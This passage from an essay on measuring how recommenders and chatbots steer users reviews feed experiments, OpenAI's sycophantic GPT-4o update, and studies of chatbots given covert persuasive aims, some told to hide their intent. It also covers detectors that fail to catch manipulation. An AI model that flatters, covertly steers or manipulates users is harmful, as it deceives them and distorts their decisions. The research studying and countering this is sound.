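Non-compliance in either group dilutes the effect here, because people could use the feed they weren't assigned. If 15% of each group did so throughout, 85% of one group and 15% of the other used the algorithmic feed. The groups then differed by 70 percentage points in actual use, and dividing the intention-to-treat effect of 0.12 by 0.70 gives about 0.17 for people who kept to their assignment. Gauthier and colleagues describe their own estimates for such people as very similar to the intention-to-treat effects. Those estimates rely on self-reported feed use, and people who occasionally looked at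 the other feed are hard to classify.

Dropout is more dangerous because it can create a false difference. If the algorithm drove liberals off X and they skipped the final survey, the remaining users would look more conservative even if nobody had changed their mind. In the X experiment, 21.8% of those who completed the first survey did not complete the last one. Dropout rates were nearly the same for the two assigned feeds, but people assigned to switch feeds dropped out slightly more often (22.7%) than people assigned to keep theirs (20.9%).

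Gauthier and colleagues applied a standard check called Lee bounds. The analyst removes the excess respondents from the group with less dropout, once by discarding its most conservative members and once by discarding its most liberal, and sees how far the estimate moves each time. Here the excess is about 2% of the group. If attitudes follow a bell curve, discarding the most extreme 2% on one side moves the group's average by about 0.05 standard deviations, so an effect of 0.12 would shrink but not disappear. The method assumes that switching feeds doesn't make some people more likely to drop out and others less likely.

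### Short tests and expensive holdouts

In *Evaluating for the Long Term* (August 2026), Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues from 15 online platforms and four universities describe how companies deal with effects that take months to appear. They report that large platforms run 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year, and that a typical one lasts between three days and three months. At least seven platforms have run some experiments on single features for three months or longer.

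Long holdouts are rare because they are expensive. Engineers have to maintain an old version of the product alongside the new one, and the company forgoes whatever the new version would have earned from the holdout group. Companies therefore reserve long holdouts for their most important changes and usually end a test early if the result is very good or very bad, so the long experiments that exist are an unrepresentative sample.

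Most of the experts thought short tests seldom get the direction of an effect wrong. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision whether to launch a change would have been the same after two weeks of testing as after two months. The size of an effect is less stable. On social media, the effect of a ranking change on the number of daily users can take about a month to reach half its final size. If it approaches that size exponentially, a one-week test captures about 15% of it, and a two-week test 28%.

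The known reversals between short-term and long-term effects often involve content quality, which matters for steering. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of its usual penalties for low-quality material such as clickbait. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. A company that relied on the one-month result would conclude that users preferred the feed with fewer penalties.

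People who leave can also distort a test. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (Ma, 2024) models a platform that new users keep joining and existing ones keep leaving. In one simulation, a new algorithm is much better for users who previously got poor recommendations and slightly worse for those who got good ones. At first fewer people leave, because the improvement takes effect quickly. But the slight worsening affects a larger and more loyal group, whose losses build up slowly, and after seven periods the platform has fewer users than it would have had with the old algorithm. An A/B test in the first period would have favoured the change. The model is theoretical, so it shows that such a reversal is possible but not how often it happens.

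These findings all concern engagement, retention and revenue, the outcomes companies track. They are little help in judging whether a feed's effect on beliefs grows or fades.

A holdout that runs for years is hard to interpret because the company keeps changing the product. The difference between the groups then reflects a sequence of algorithms, and nobody can tell from the holdout alone which of them caused it. Sigerson and colleagues suggest that short tests of each change might help separate their effects, but they list this among the unsolved problems.

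### Interference through training data

A chronological feed has a major advantage as a baseline because it does not learn from user data. A comparison group that uses a ranked feed or an assistant instead is exposed to symbiosis bias, in which the behavior of one group affects the system serving the other through shared training data.

When the algorithms share data, a longer experiment can miss a larger part of the true difference in their performance. In the case where Li and colleagues proved that the comparison favours the wrong algorithm, the true gap grows in proportion to the number of rounds of recommendations, but the gap measured under data sharing grows only with the logarithm of that number.

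One alternative is a switchback experiment, in which the platform gives everyone the same version at any one time and alternates between the two. But a person may see a product under one version and buy it under the other, as Li and colleagues point out. This is a severe problem for steering. If the travel assistant persuades someone in the first week that independent hotels are risky, she will still believe it in the second, when the operator has switched to the harmless version. The X experiment suggests that such carry-over can last for at least seven weeks. Another method, which Li and colleagues attribute to Si, pools the data instead of splitting it and weights each training example by how likely it is to have come from each version. To use this method, the company has to change how it trains its models.

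Even a chronological feed is subject to some interference. Milli and colleagues note that an algorithm may change what people post, since they learn which posts it promotes. If politicians write angrier posts because anger spreads, users of both feeds read those posts, and comparing the feeds does not measure that part of the algorithm's influence.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A live experiment can avoid all these problems and still miss the steering if it measures the wrong outcome. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

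The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

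Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test with a small number of users. It measured their ratings, their preferences between answers shown side by side, and how they used the product. The results were favourable. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision and admitted that its A/B tests "didn't have the right signals".

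The test showed whether users liked the new model. But because training had rewarded the model for being liked, the test could not show whether users liked it for helping them or for flattering them. Adding participants would only have made the measure of approval more precise. The favourable ratings are also weak evidence that users wanted flattery, since few of those who gave a thumbs-up can have known they were getting it instead of the advice they had asked for.

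From OpenAI's standpoint, the model learned this influence without the company intending it. OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage sycophancy, and the company withdrew the update within days. Its explanation of the cause is plausible and consistent with what Williams and colleagues had produced with simulated users a few months earlier. But OpenAI did not report a comparison with a model trained the same way without the ratings, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed. It also did not measure how much the flattery changed what people believed or did, so that effect is unknown too.

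OpenAI could have run a better test by asking people some weeks later whether they had gone through with a plan they had discussed with ChatGPT, and comparing users of the new model with users of the old one. Suppose that 1% of users bring up a risky plan, that 20% of them would normally go through with it, and that the new model raises this to 30%. If OpenAI asks everyone about their plans, and 20% of the other users say they went through with theirs whichever model they have, the groups differ by only 0.1 percentage points. Detecting that difference takes about 2.5 million people per group. If OpenAI instead asks only people who mentioned a risky plan before the test began, it needs about 250 per group.

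## Experiments with recruited users and chatbots given a hidden aim

Researchers who build the chatbot themselves avoid the problem that OpenAI ran into, because they decide in advance what it should push people towards and so know what to measure. They write an aim into its standing instructions, such as getting people to prefer a risky investment, and hide it from participants. They ask each participant for an opinion or preference, randomly assign people to this chatbot or a control, let them talk for a few minutes, and ask again. Some experiments then offer a choice with money at stake.

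The researchers operate the chatbot in these experiments, so the operator's intention is known. The experiments measure how much a chatbot can influence users and which warning signs accompany that influence. Like performative power, this influence is a capacity. A product on the market may have no hidden aim, so the results do not show that any product steers its users.

### Google DeepMind's nine studies

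*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments of this kind by Google DeepMind, with 10,101 participants in total. Each tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on one topic (policy, finance or health) in one country (the United States, the United Kingdom or India). In the policy studies, the chatbot argued for or against a proposal, such as letting the police use live facial recognition in public. In the finance studies, it promoted one of two invented funds, one steady and one risky, and in the health studies, one of two invented supplements.

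About a third of the participants talked to a chatbot that had a covert goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics, a condition the researchers call explicit steering. Another third talked to a chatbot that had only the covert goal and instructions not to invent facts or deceive. The rest read static information cards.

Everyone gave a rating from 0 to 100 before and after. People who began on the opposite side counted as flipped if they crossed the midpoint. People who were neutral or already leaned the right way counted as strengthened if they moved at least half of the remaining distance, for example from 60 to 80. The researchers' counts give these shares:

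| Outcome | Cards | Covert goal alone | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy, strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Finance, flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance, strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Health, flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health, strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |

Akbulut and colleagues report the effects as odds ratios. In the fourth row, 49% is odds of 0.96 to 1 and 17% is odds of 0.20 to 1, so the odds ratio is 4.76, the largest in the nine studies. On policy and finance, both chatbots changed significantly more people's minds than the cards did. On health, explicit steering reversed the views of more people than the cards did, but the covert goal alone strengthened the views of fewer.

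The chatbots changed people's actions less than their opinions. In the card group, 34% were willing to sign a petition on the policy, compared with 39% and 40% in the chatbot groups, and donations did not differ significantly. In the finance studies, 52% of the card group staked a small bonus on their chosen investments, compared with 60% and 62% of the chatbot groups. People staked the bonus on whatever mix of funds they had chosen, so this measures how committed they were to their choice, not what they chose. The health chatbots had no detectable effect on what people did.

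### A control that also pushes

The control group's cards were one-sided too. Each participant saw arguments for only one option, or praise for one product and criticism of the other. The odds ratios therefore compare two ways of pushing people, and the chatbot's total effect, measured against balanced information or none, could be larger. The studies also don't separate the effect of the aim from the effect of having a conversation. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that talking may have helped people understand the technical details of the funds. A chatbot with no aim would have tested this. The e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues included such a chatbot, which merely listed sponsored books first, and conversation by itself made little difference.

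The control also complicates the comparison between topics. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that manipulation was most effective in finance and least effective in health. Yet explicit steering strengthened the preferences of 59% of eligible people in health and only 49% in finance. The odds ratio is much higher in finance because the finance cards strengthened so few people's preferences. The health cards presented reviews from a focus group, which participants may have found more convincing than the analysts' views on the finance cards. Participants also rated the health chatbot as more repetitive and less helpful than the others, so the chatbot may account for some of the difference.

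The comparisons between countries pool the chatbot groups with the card group. They therefore show that people in different countries change their minds and sign petitions at different rates, but they don't show that the chatbot affected them differently. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. The Indian participants were more willing to act on policy and health, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. British and American participants differed in only 5 of 12 comparisons.

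To show that, the researchers would have to compare the gap between chatbot and cards in one country with the same gap in another. In the policy studies, roughly 180 people per condition in each country could have flipped. With groups of that size, the two gaps would have to differ by about 20 percentage points for the researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### Whether manipulative language predicts the effect

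An auditor could read transcripts instead of running an experiment if manipulative language reliably accompanied successful steering. Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to check every chatbot reply in the policy studies for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, and blaming an out-group. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and in 8.8% with the covert goal alone.

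A chatbot with a persuasive goal can therefore manipulate users to some extent without being told to. In further conversations with simulated users, a chatbot instructed only to help the user decide used a cue in 1.9% of its replies, compared with 22.3% for the covert goal alone and 64.5% for explicit steering.

With real users, explicit steering more than tripled the rate of cues compared with the covert goal alone, yet the two chatbots changed people's policy views about equally often. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the frequency of cues does not consistently predict success. The evidence for this is weaker than it appears, because the policy studies could reliably detect a difference of about nine percentage points in how often the chatbots changed people's views, and the observed difference was between three and four. In finance and health, explicit steering did significantly better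 than the covert goal alone on some measures of belief, but the researchers did not count cues there because they had validated their judge only on policy conversations.

People who encountered appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move towards the chatbot's position, while blaming an out-group and casting doubt on other sources of information were associated with larger changes in belief. Nobody randomized the cues, however, so the appeals to guilt may not have caused the resistance. A chatbot may resort to guilt because a user is already resisting. The judge was also right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% of the time on a set of borderline ones, and errors of this kind weaken any correlation.

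Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, looked for the same connection in a dataset they call PUPPET. They had 1,035 people in the US and UK ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, for example on loneliness or whether to start investing. The chatbot had a hidden aim that would harm the user, one that would benefit the user, or no hidden aim. In some conditions it drew on a profile of the user. Before and after the conversation, participants rated a statement related to the aim, such as the claim that investing more money is generally beneficial even at high risk.

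The researchers then ran several existing detectors of manipulation and dishonesty on the conversations. The detectors' scores had correlations of between −0.05 and 0.04 with the size of the belief change, none distinguishable from zero. Low power does not explain this, because a study with 1,035 conversations has 80% power to detect a correlation of about 0.09. Only an overall rating of persuasiveness correlated with the change, at 0.137, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation. However, these tests treated people who moved away from the chatbot's advice the same as those who followed it, so a detector could be somewhat better at predicting movement towards the chatbot's aim.

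Shen and colleagues also asked four language models to predict each person's final rating from the transcript and the initial rating. The predicted changes had correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 with the actual ones. However, the best model's typical error was 20 points, and the actual changes had a standard deviation of about 22, so guessing the average change for everyone would have been almost as accurate. Part of the correlation may also come from the initial rating, since someone who starts at 95 can hardly move up. Adding the person's demographics and personality scores made little difference. Such predictions could help an auditor decide which conversations to examine first, but the auditor would still need to ask people what they believe.

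### Whether people notice

Users might detect steering better than software does. Salvi and colleagues asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. They also added two groups with a persuasive chatbot to the three groups described earlier. In one, participants received a warning at the start and saw "Sponsored" labels on the promoted books. In the other, the chatbot had instructions to hide that it was persuading. Each group had about 400 people.

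| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Persuasive chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chatbot with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuasive chatbot hiding its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of the books a person named that were sponsored, and anyone who noticed nothing scores zero. In the persuasive group, 22.3% of people reported bias, and on average 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored, which gives the whole group an average score of 17.9%. The few people who noticed the persuasion could therefore usually tell what the chatbot was promoting.

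Hidden persuasion is even harder to detect by surveying users. When the chatbot hid its intent, 14.6% of users reported bias, compared with about 10% of the neutral chatbot's users (inferred from the published scores). Users of the chatbot with hidden intent chose sponsored books 14 percentage points more often than the neutral group, but reported bias only five points more often. Detecting the steering would take about 180 people per group using their choices, or about 670 using their reports.

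The chatbots' methods may explain why so few people noticed. They added caveats to unsponsored books and described them briefly and flatly. A user who reads one dull description has little reason to suspect anything, because the bias lies in the contrast with the other descriptions. The caveats and flat descriptions predicted the choice of a sponsored book more strongly than any form of praise did, but the chatbots chose their own tactics, so the association may not be causal.

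Salvi and colleagues found that the warning and labels did not significantly reduce the persuasion. Their standard errors are consistent with anything from a reduction of 12 percentage points to an increase of one, so labels may help somewhat. They also recruited the last two groups in February 2026, about two weeks after the first three, so this comparison is not randomized.

### Warnings during the conversation

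More detailed warnings had a much larger effect in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026). In this experiment, 488 Americans sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as nudging someone who asked about money towards risky decisions. After the chatbot's third reply, a random half saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, and from then on they saw tags on replies that used a manipulative tactic. Clicking on a reply highlighted the relevant phrase, named the tactic and explained what hidden aim it might serve.

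On a 100-point scale, people's beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim without warnings and 3.3 points with them. This 12-point difference is about half a standard deviation, and the experiment was large enough to reliably detect a difference of about six points.

The warnings caused the 12-point gap between the groups, but the 15.3-point shift among unwarned people doesn't measure the chatbot's effect, because no group talked to an honest chatbot. The researchers had also offered participants the topics on which their initial belief and confidence were lowest, and unusually low ratings tend to rise when people answer again. If this accounted for five points in both groups, the chatbot would have moved unwarned people by 10.3 points and warned people by −1.7. The gap would still be 12 points, but the researchers' headline figure, a 78% reduction in belief shift,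 would no longer describe what the warnings did to the chatbot's influence.

It is unclear whether the warnings worked by helping people recognize particular tactics or by making them distrust everything the chatbot wrote. Trust in its good intentions fell from 5.0 to 3.5 on a seven-point scale. Smith and colleagues did not test the warnings with an honest chatbot, where they might lead people to reject good advice. People who have just read that a chatbot is manipulating them may also be reluctant to admit that it changed their minds. Warned participants disputed the substance of the chatbot's advice in 28.4% of their messages and tried to redirect it in 24.0%, for example by asking for other options or refusing a suggestion. Only 4.6% of their messages challenged its motives, and 40.5% showed no resistance.

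The interface based its warnings on the tactic and aim that the chatbot chose before each reply, which an outsider would not have access to. Smith and colleagues also tried having a separate language model identify the tactics from the text, but its agreement with two human annotators was barely better than chance. The two annotators agreed only moderately with each other. Anyone adding such warnings to a commercial chatbot without the operator's help would first need a more reliable way to identify tactics from the text.

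### Four weeks of assigned use

These conversations lasted minutes, whereas a trial run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab lasted 28 days. Its results are in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* by Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) and *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* by Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025). ChatGPT had no hidden aim in this trial. The researchers studied how its manner and the topics of conversation affected users' loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

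Fang and colleagues assigned each participant to use ChatGPT through text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they chose, which made nine groups. Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. By the end, they were on average slightly less lonely but socialized less. Because every group used ChatGPT, nobody can tell whether it caused either change. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the season as other possible causes.

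People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. This is a correlation, because the researchers did not randomize the amount of use, and people who socialized less at the start tended to use it more.

Even the randomized comparison between voice and text is hard to interpret. After adjusting for time spent, the researchers found less loneliness and dependence among voice users. But the voices increased average daily use from 4.4 minutes with text to 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging one. Someone who chats by text for as long as a typical voice user is unusually keen, so comparing people who spent equal time compares different kinds of people, which random assignment was supposed to prevent. The intention-to-treat effect avoids this problem because it doesn't adjust for time spent.

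Assigned use also differs from ordinary use. Some participants had to discuss a set question each day, such as their most treasured memory, and nobody could choose the chatbot's voice. Average use was 5.3 minutes a day, which suggests that many people did little more than the study required. All four outcomes came from questionnaires. Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited completed the trial, and those who stayed may have got on better with the chatbot than those who left.

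In Phang and colleagues' data from the ChatGPT platform, most signs of emotional conversation were 3 to 10 times as common in voice chats as in text chats. Those data could not show whether voice caused the difference. When the researchers assigned people to voice or text, the pattern disappeared, and by some measures the text conversations were more emotional. Phang and colleagues infer that people who want emotional contact choose voice. If so, the difference on the platform is largely due to what users already wanted.

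### From one conversation to months of use

None of the experiments with a hidden aim measured beliefs after the session ended. Ethical rules make this difficult, because researchers who deceive participants have to tell them the truth afterwards. A survey a month later would then measure the combined effects of the chatbot and of learning that it had been manipulative. In the e-book experiment, learning about the sponsorship led only about 5% of the people in the persuasive groups to switch from keeping their book to taking the cash, so learning the truth does not necessarily undo a choice. Researchers could postpone the explanation until after a follow-up survey, but participants would live with the manipulated belief in the meantime.

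How much of a change survives matters more than its initial size. Suppose each conversation moves a belief by s points, and a share r of the accumulated change remains when the next conversation begins. After many conversations, the total change approaches

s / (1 − r)

If each conversation adds one point, the total never exceeds about 1.1 points when a tenth of the change survives, but approaches 10 points when nine tenths survive. An experiment that asks people for their views immediately afterwards estimates s but not r. The formula also assumes that every conversation is equally persuasive, although users may grow more trusting or more sceptical.

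Some changes do last. In an experiment by Costello and colleagues, cited by Shen and colleagues, conversations with an AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. But giving someone evidence against a false belief may have a more lasting effect than promoting a supplement, and the attitudes that persisted in the X experiment may have lasted because people kept following the accounts they had found.

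Several features of the experiments probably made the effects larger than they would be in ordinary use. The researchers chose the topics and required a minimum number of messages. Akbulut and colleagues prohibited participants in the policy studies from leaving the browser window, and Salvi and colleagues asked theirs not to look up books online. In ordinary use, a traveller can close the travel assistant, read reviews of the hotel or ask a friend.

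Other features make these experiments likely to understate how much a deployed system could steer its users. Salvi and colleagues picked the sponsored books at random, whereas an advertiser would promote books that suited the reader. A commercial assistant may store months of conversations and detect when its user is tired or in a hurry. The experimental chatbots also got their aims from a few lines of instructions that applied to everyone, but an influence learned in training can be more selective. The model that Williams and colleagues trained behaved badly only with the simulated users who rewarded it. A short experiment with a few hundred typical people would probably miss such selective behavior.

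Researchers cannot ethically expose people to a harmful hidden aim for months, but they could use a harmless one. They might have the travel assistant favour one of two equally good hotel chains for several weeks, and compare its users with people given the same assistant without that instruction and people given no assistant. They would record bookings for a month after the last conversation and only then reveal the aim. Detecting a five-point rise would require about 1,000 bookings per group. If people dropped out at the same rate as in the trial by OpenAI and MIT, the researchers would have to recruit about 7,800 people, all of them planning a trip.

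## Counterfactual analysis of interaction logs

Companies that run chatbots and recommenders already have records of millions of interactions, showing what the system displayed and what the user did next. Analysing these logs costs far less than recruiting thousands of travellers, and the logs record people using the product for their own purposes. But the system chose what to show each user based on who they were and what they had asked, not at random, so the analyst has to construct the counterfactual baseline afterwards.

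### Weighting by propensity

Suppose an operator wants to know whether its assistant increases purchases by mentioning a product. The log contains 1,000 chats about shopping and 1,000 about homework.

| Topic | Chats with a mention | Share who bought | Chats without a mention | Share who bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 800 | 30% | 200 | 25% |
| Homework | 100 | 2% | 900 | 2% |
| Both | 900 | 26.9% | 1,100 | 6.2% |

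When the assistant mentions a product, purchases are only five percentage points higher in shopping conversations and no higher in homework conversations. Most of the 20.7-point raw gap in the bottom row exists because the assistant mentions products mainly to people who came to shop. A larger log would not bring the estimate closer to the true effect, since the 95% confidence interval for the raw gap (17.5 to 23.9 points) is already narrow and lies far from that effect.

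The propensity is the probability that the system would show a particular item or answer in a given context. Here the propensity of a mention is 0.8 in a shopping chat and 0.1 in a homework chat. To correct the comparison, the analyst weights each chat by one divided by the probability of what happened in it, whether that was a mention or no mention. A shopping chat with a mention counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times, and a homework chat with a mention counts 1/0.1 = 10 times, so the 800 shopping chats and the 100 homework chats with mentions each count as 1,000 chats. Shopping and homework chats without a mention get weights of 5 and 1.11. Both groups are now half shopping and half homework, as they would be if a coin flip had decided who saw a mention. The weighted purchase rates are 16% with a mention and 13.5% without. The difference of 2.5 points is the average of the differences within the two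 kinds of chat, which are five points and zero.

The correction costs precision, because a few chats with large weights dominate the result. The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted observations that would be about as informative:

(Σw)² / Σw² = 2,000² / (800 × 1.25² + 100 × 10²) ≈ 356

After weighting, the 900 chats with a mention have an effective sample size of about 356, by a rule of thumb that assumes purchases vary equally in all chats. The weighted effect has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so its confidence interval runs from −1.2 to 6.2, and detecting an effect of 2.5 points with 80% power would take about 8,900 chats. If the assistant mentioned products in only 1% of homework chats, ten chats with a mention would have to represent all 1,000, and the effective sample size of the group with mentions would fall to 40. If it never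 mentioned products in homework chats, weighting could not estimate the effect of a mention in those chats.

Weighting removes only the differences that the propensities capture. For example, an assistant might mention products more often to shoppers who write that they need something by Friday, while the analyst has recorded only the topic. The shoppers who saw a mention were already keener to buy, so the weighted estimate of its effect is still too high. Using the system's own probabilities would solve this, but companies seldom log them because calculating one for every item in a large catalogue takes a lot of computation. With chatbots, the probability of any particular answer, word for word, is also so tiny that dividing by it gives useless weights.

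### Logging an answer that the user did not see

*Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) presents a method that avoids both problems. A chatbot picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Many recommenders also choose partly at random. What a particular user sees therefore depends partly on chance, which makes each interaction an experiment with one participant. Using these experiments requires knowing what the system could have shown the user instead.

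1. Whenever the assistant answers, the operator also stores one other answer that it could have given to the same user at that moment, along with the relative probability of the two. If the system had a 3% chance of giving the first answer and a 1% chance of giving the second, the first has a relative probability of 75%.
2. The analyst checks both answers for the feature of interest, here a product mention.
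3. She drops every pair in which both answers contain a mention or neither does.
4. Among the remaining pairs, she compares users who saw the answer with the mention and users who saw the one without. She weights each user by one divided by the relative probability of the answer that the user saw.

The user's question, mood and history are the same for both answers in a pair, so they cannot explain which answer appeared. The analyst does not need to know them or to model how the system uses them.

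Suppose that in each of the 2,000 chats the assistant writes two answers independently and shows one at random, so that every relative probability is one half. Exactly one of the two answers contains a mention in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of shopping chats and 18% of homework chats, which leaves 320 shopping pairs and 180 homework pairs. Among these pairs, 19.9% of the users who saw the mention bought something, compared with 16.7% of the others, so the analyst estimates an effect of 3.2 percentage points without knowing which chats were about shopping.

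The result differs from 2.5 because the method averages over the chats in which the system could have taken either action, and 64% of those are about shopping. Both numbers are correct, but they describe different populations. The method also discards three quarters of the data. Detecting an effect of 3.2 points with 80% power would take about 18,000 chats.

The discarded pairs are left out because the mention doesn't vary within them. Counting them as zeros would shrink the estimate from 3.2 points to 0.8. Comparing pairs with two mentions to pairs with none would repeat the original mistake of mostly comparing shoppers with pupils.

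The stored answers can also serve as a placebo test for confounding in an ordinary log analysis, as Athey and colleagues propose. An answer that the user never saw cannot have affected her, so if it seems to have an effect, the analysis is detecting differences between users. Among the users in the example who saw no mention, 16.7% bought something if the stored alternative contained one, and only 3.1% if it did not. The alternative predicts purchases only because it reflects what kind of chat this was.

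An operator that didn't log probabilities can sometimes reconstruct them by rerunning the system on the stored conversation. If the user saw a mention, the operator reruns the system until it has produced, say, five answers with a mention. If this takes 20 runs, the conversation gets a weight of 20/5 = 4. This method gives the right weight on average, whereas running the system a fixed number of times and inverting the observed frequency gives weights that are too large on average. The operator also excludes conversations in which the system nearly always does the same thing, because their weights would be huge and hard to estimate.

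Reruns are valid only if the system has not changed since it gave the original answers. The analyst can test this by checking, for example, that among conversations where about 30% of reruns contain a mention, about 30% of the original answers did too. Companies update most recommenders too often for reruns to work, but providers of language models tend to keep older versions available for a while. Generating a second answer doubles the computation for each conversation included, though the operator can do it later and only for a sample.

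### What the paired estimate means

Answers that mention a product may also be longer, warmer or more confident than answers that don't. The estimated effect of a mention includes the effects of these other differences. An operator can use this estimate to predict what would happen if the assistant always gave the answer with the mention. A regulator may instead want to know whether the warm tone, rather than the mention itself, led users to buy the product. This requires pairs of equally warm answers in which only one mentions the product. If the system always changes tone and mention together, their effects can't be separated using the log.

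The method assumes that chance alone determined which of the two answers the user saw. The stored alternative must have had a real chance of appearing, so logging the second-ranked answer does not help if the system always shows the top-ranked one. Athey and colleagues demonstrate the method's benefit with a constructed example, in which a recommender matches loan appeals to potential lenders partly on a trait that the analyst cannot observe. As the matching gets stronger, the estimate from an ordinary regression that controls for the observed traits moves further from the true effect, while the paired estimate stays close to it.

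The method's worst limitation for detecting steering is that it works only when the system's answers vary. If the travel assistant recommends the hotel chain in every conversation about Lisbon, both answers in every pair will recommend the chain, and the analyst will drop all the pairs. The method therefore cannot detect the most consistent steering, and measuring it requires a holdout or a change to the assistant's instructions. The estimate also excludes gradual influence. If earlier conversations have convinced a traveller that independent hotels are risky, she brings that belief to both answers.

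In the paired design, both answers respond to the same request from the same person, so what that person wanted cannot by itself explain a difference in purchases between those who saw one kind of answer and those who saw the other. These data do not show why the assistant mentions products, whether because of its training or its instructions.

### How much of Netflix viewing its recommendations cause

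Netflix recommends what it expects users to like, so a user who watches a recommended title might have chosen it anyway. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of recommendations from users' own preferences, using 35 days of viewing by about two million American users choosing from around 7,000 titles. Five of the six researchers worked for Netflix, and the sixth was a paid contractor.

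The researchers built a statistical model of what each user watches on a given day, if anything. The model gives each title an appeal, inferred from what the user has watched before, and adds a bonus if the title is among her recommendations. The bonus depends on the title and how prominently the page displays it. To estimate the bonus, the researchers relied on the small experiments that Netflix's recommender deliberately runs to learn. They controlled for the information about users and titles that the recommender had, and treated the remaining variation in what it showed as random. Outsiders could hardly make that assumption, because they don't know what information the recommender had.

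The researchers used this model to compare a user to whom Netflix chose to recommend a title with an average user who did not get the recommendation. The difference in their chances of watching the title has three parts. The following figures are invented but roughly match the proportions in the study.

| Viewings per 1,000 users | Title not recommended | Title recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Average users | 1 | 3 |
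| Users whom Netflix targets | 16 | 30 |

The gap is 30 − 1 = 29 viewings. Of these, 15 occur because the targeted users were more likely to watch the title even without a recommendation (16 − 1). Another two come from the effect a recommendation has on anyone (3 − 1). The remaining 12 arise because a recommendation adds 14 viewings among targeted users but only two among average users. In the actual estimates, existing taste accounted for 51.3% of the gap, mere exposure for 6.8%, and targeting for 41.9%.

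The researchers tested the model against a randomized experiment. They assigned users to eight groups of about a million each and, for five weeks, showed each group one category of titles more often, such as scripted shows, in place of randomly chosen titles outside that category. They then measured what users watched instead of the titles that were recommended less. If a title loses 100 viewings this way, for example, 20 might go to one rival, while 50 of the users might watch nothing. The researchers had fitted the model only to users outside these groups, but its predictions of these shares had a correlation of 0.86 with the experimental results and explained 73% of their variation. The bonuses were also similar when the researchers estimated them from part of the experimental data.

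This is a much better check than most log studies have. But the experiment made modest changes to what people saw and measured how they switched between titles, so it supports the division into 51.3%, 41.9% and 6.8% only indirectly. That division depends on the model's form as well as the data.

### Whether targeting is steering

If the comparison is with the same user without the recommendation, exposure and targeting both count as steering, because they consist of viewing that would not otherwise have happened. Together they make up 48.7% of the gap, and the remaining 51.3% is demand-driven viewing that would have happened anyway.

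The study contains no evidence that Netflix has found people who are easily influenced, though the word "targeting" may suggest it. Zielnicki and colleagues gave every user the same bonus for a given title in a given place, so their model has no users who are unusually responsive to recommendations. The targeting effect comes from existing taste. A recommendation that triples the odds of watching raises a 0.1% chance to 0.3%, but a 10% chance to 25%, so it adds many more percentage points for someone already inclined towards the title. Much of the effect that the study attributes to targeting therefore comes from showing people things they were already fairly likely to enjoy, which is presumably what most subscribers want.

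Zielnicki and colleagues make no precise claims about whether users are better off, because a recommendation could work by informing people or merely by attracting their attention. Their estimate of users' existing tastes also includes any effects of earlier recommendations, as did the viewing histories that the YouTube bots copied.

Here too, the total effect depends heavily on the baseline. In the model, people would watch on 16% fewer occasions if Netflix recommended titles at random, 12% fewer if it recommended the most popular titles to everyone, and 4% fewer if it used a standard personalized method from about ten years ago. The 12% figure is relevant to an objection to personalization as such, and the 4% figure to an objection only to its recent refinements. All three figures assume that users would trust the recommendations as much as they do now, so the researchers think the figures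 are probably too low.

### The same feed with the algorithm on and off

No model is needed to estimate what the alternative system would have shown if someone records it. Milli and colleagues did this in February 2023 by saving both Twitter feeds of 806 people. These counterfactual feeds serve the same purpose as the counterfactual bots on YouTube, but come from real users.

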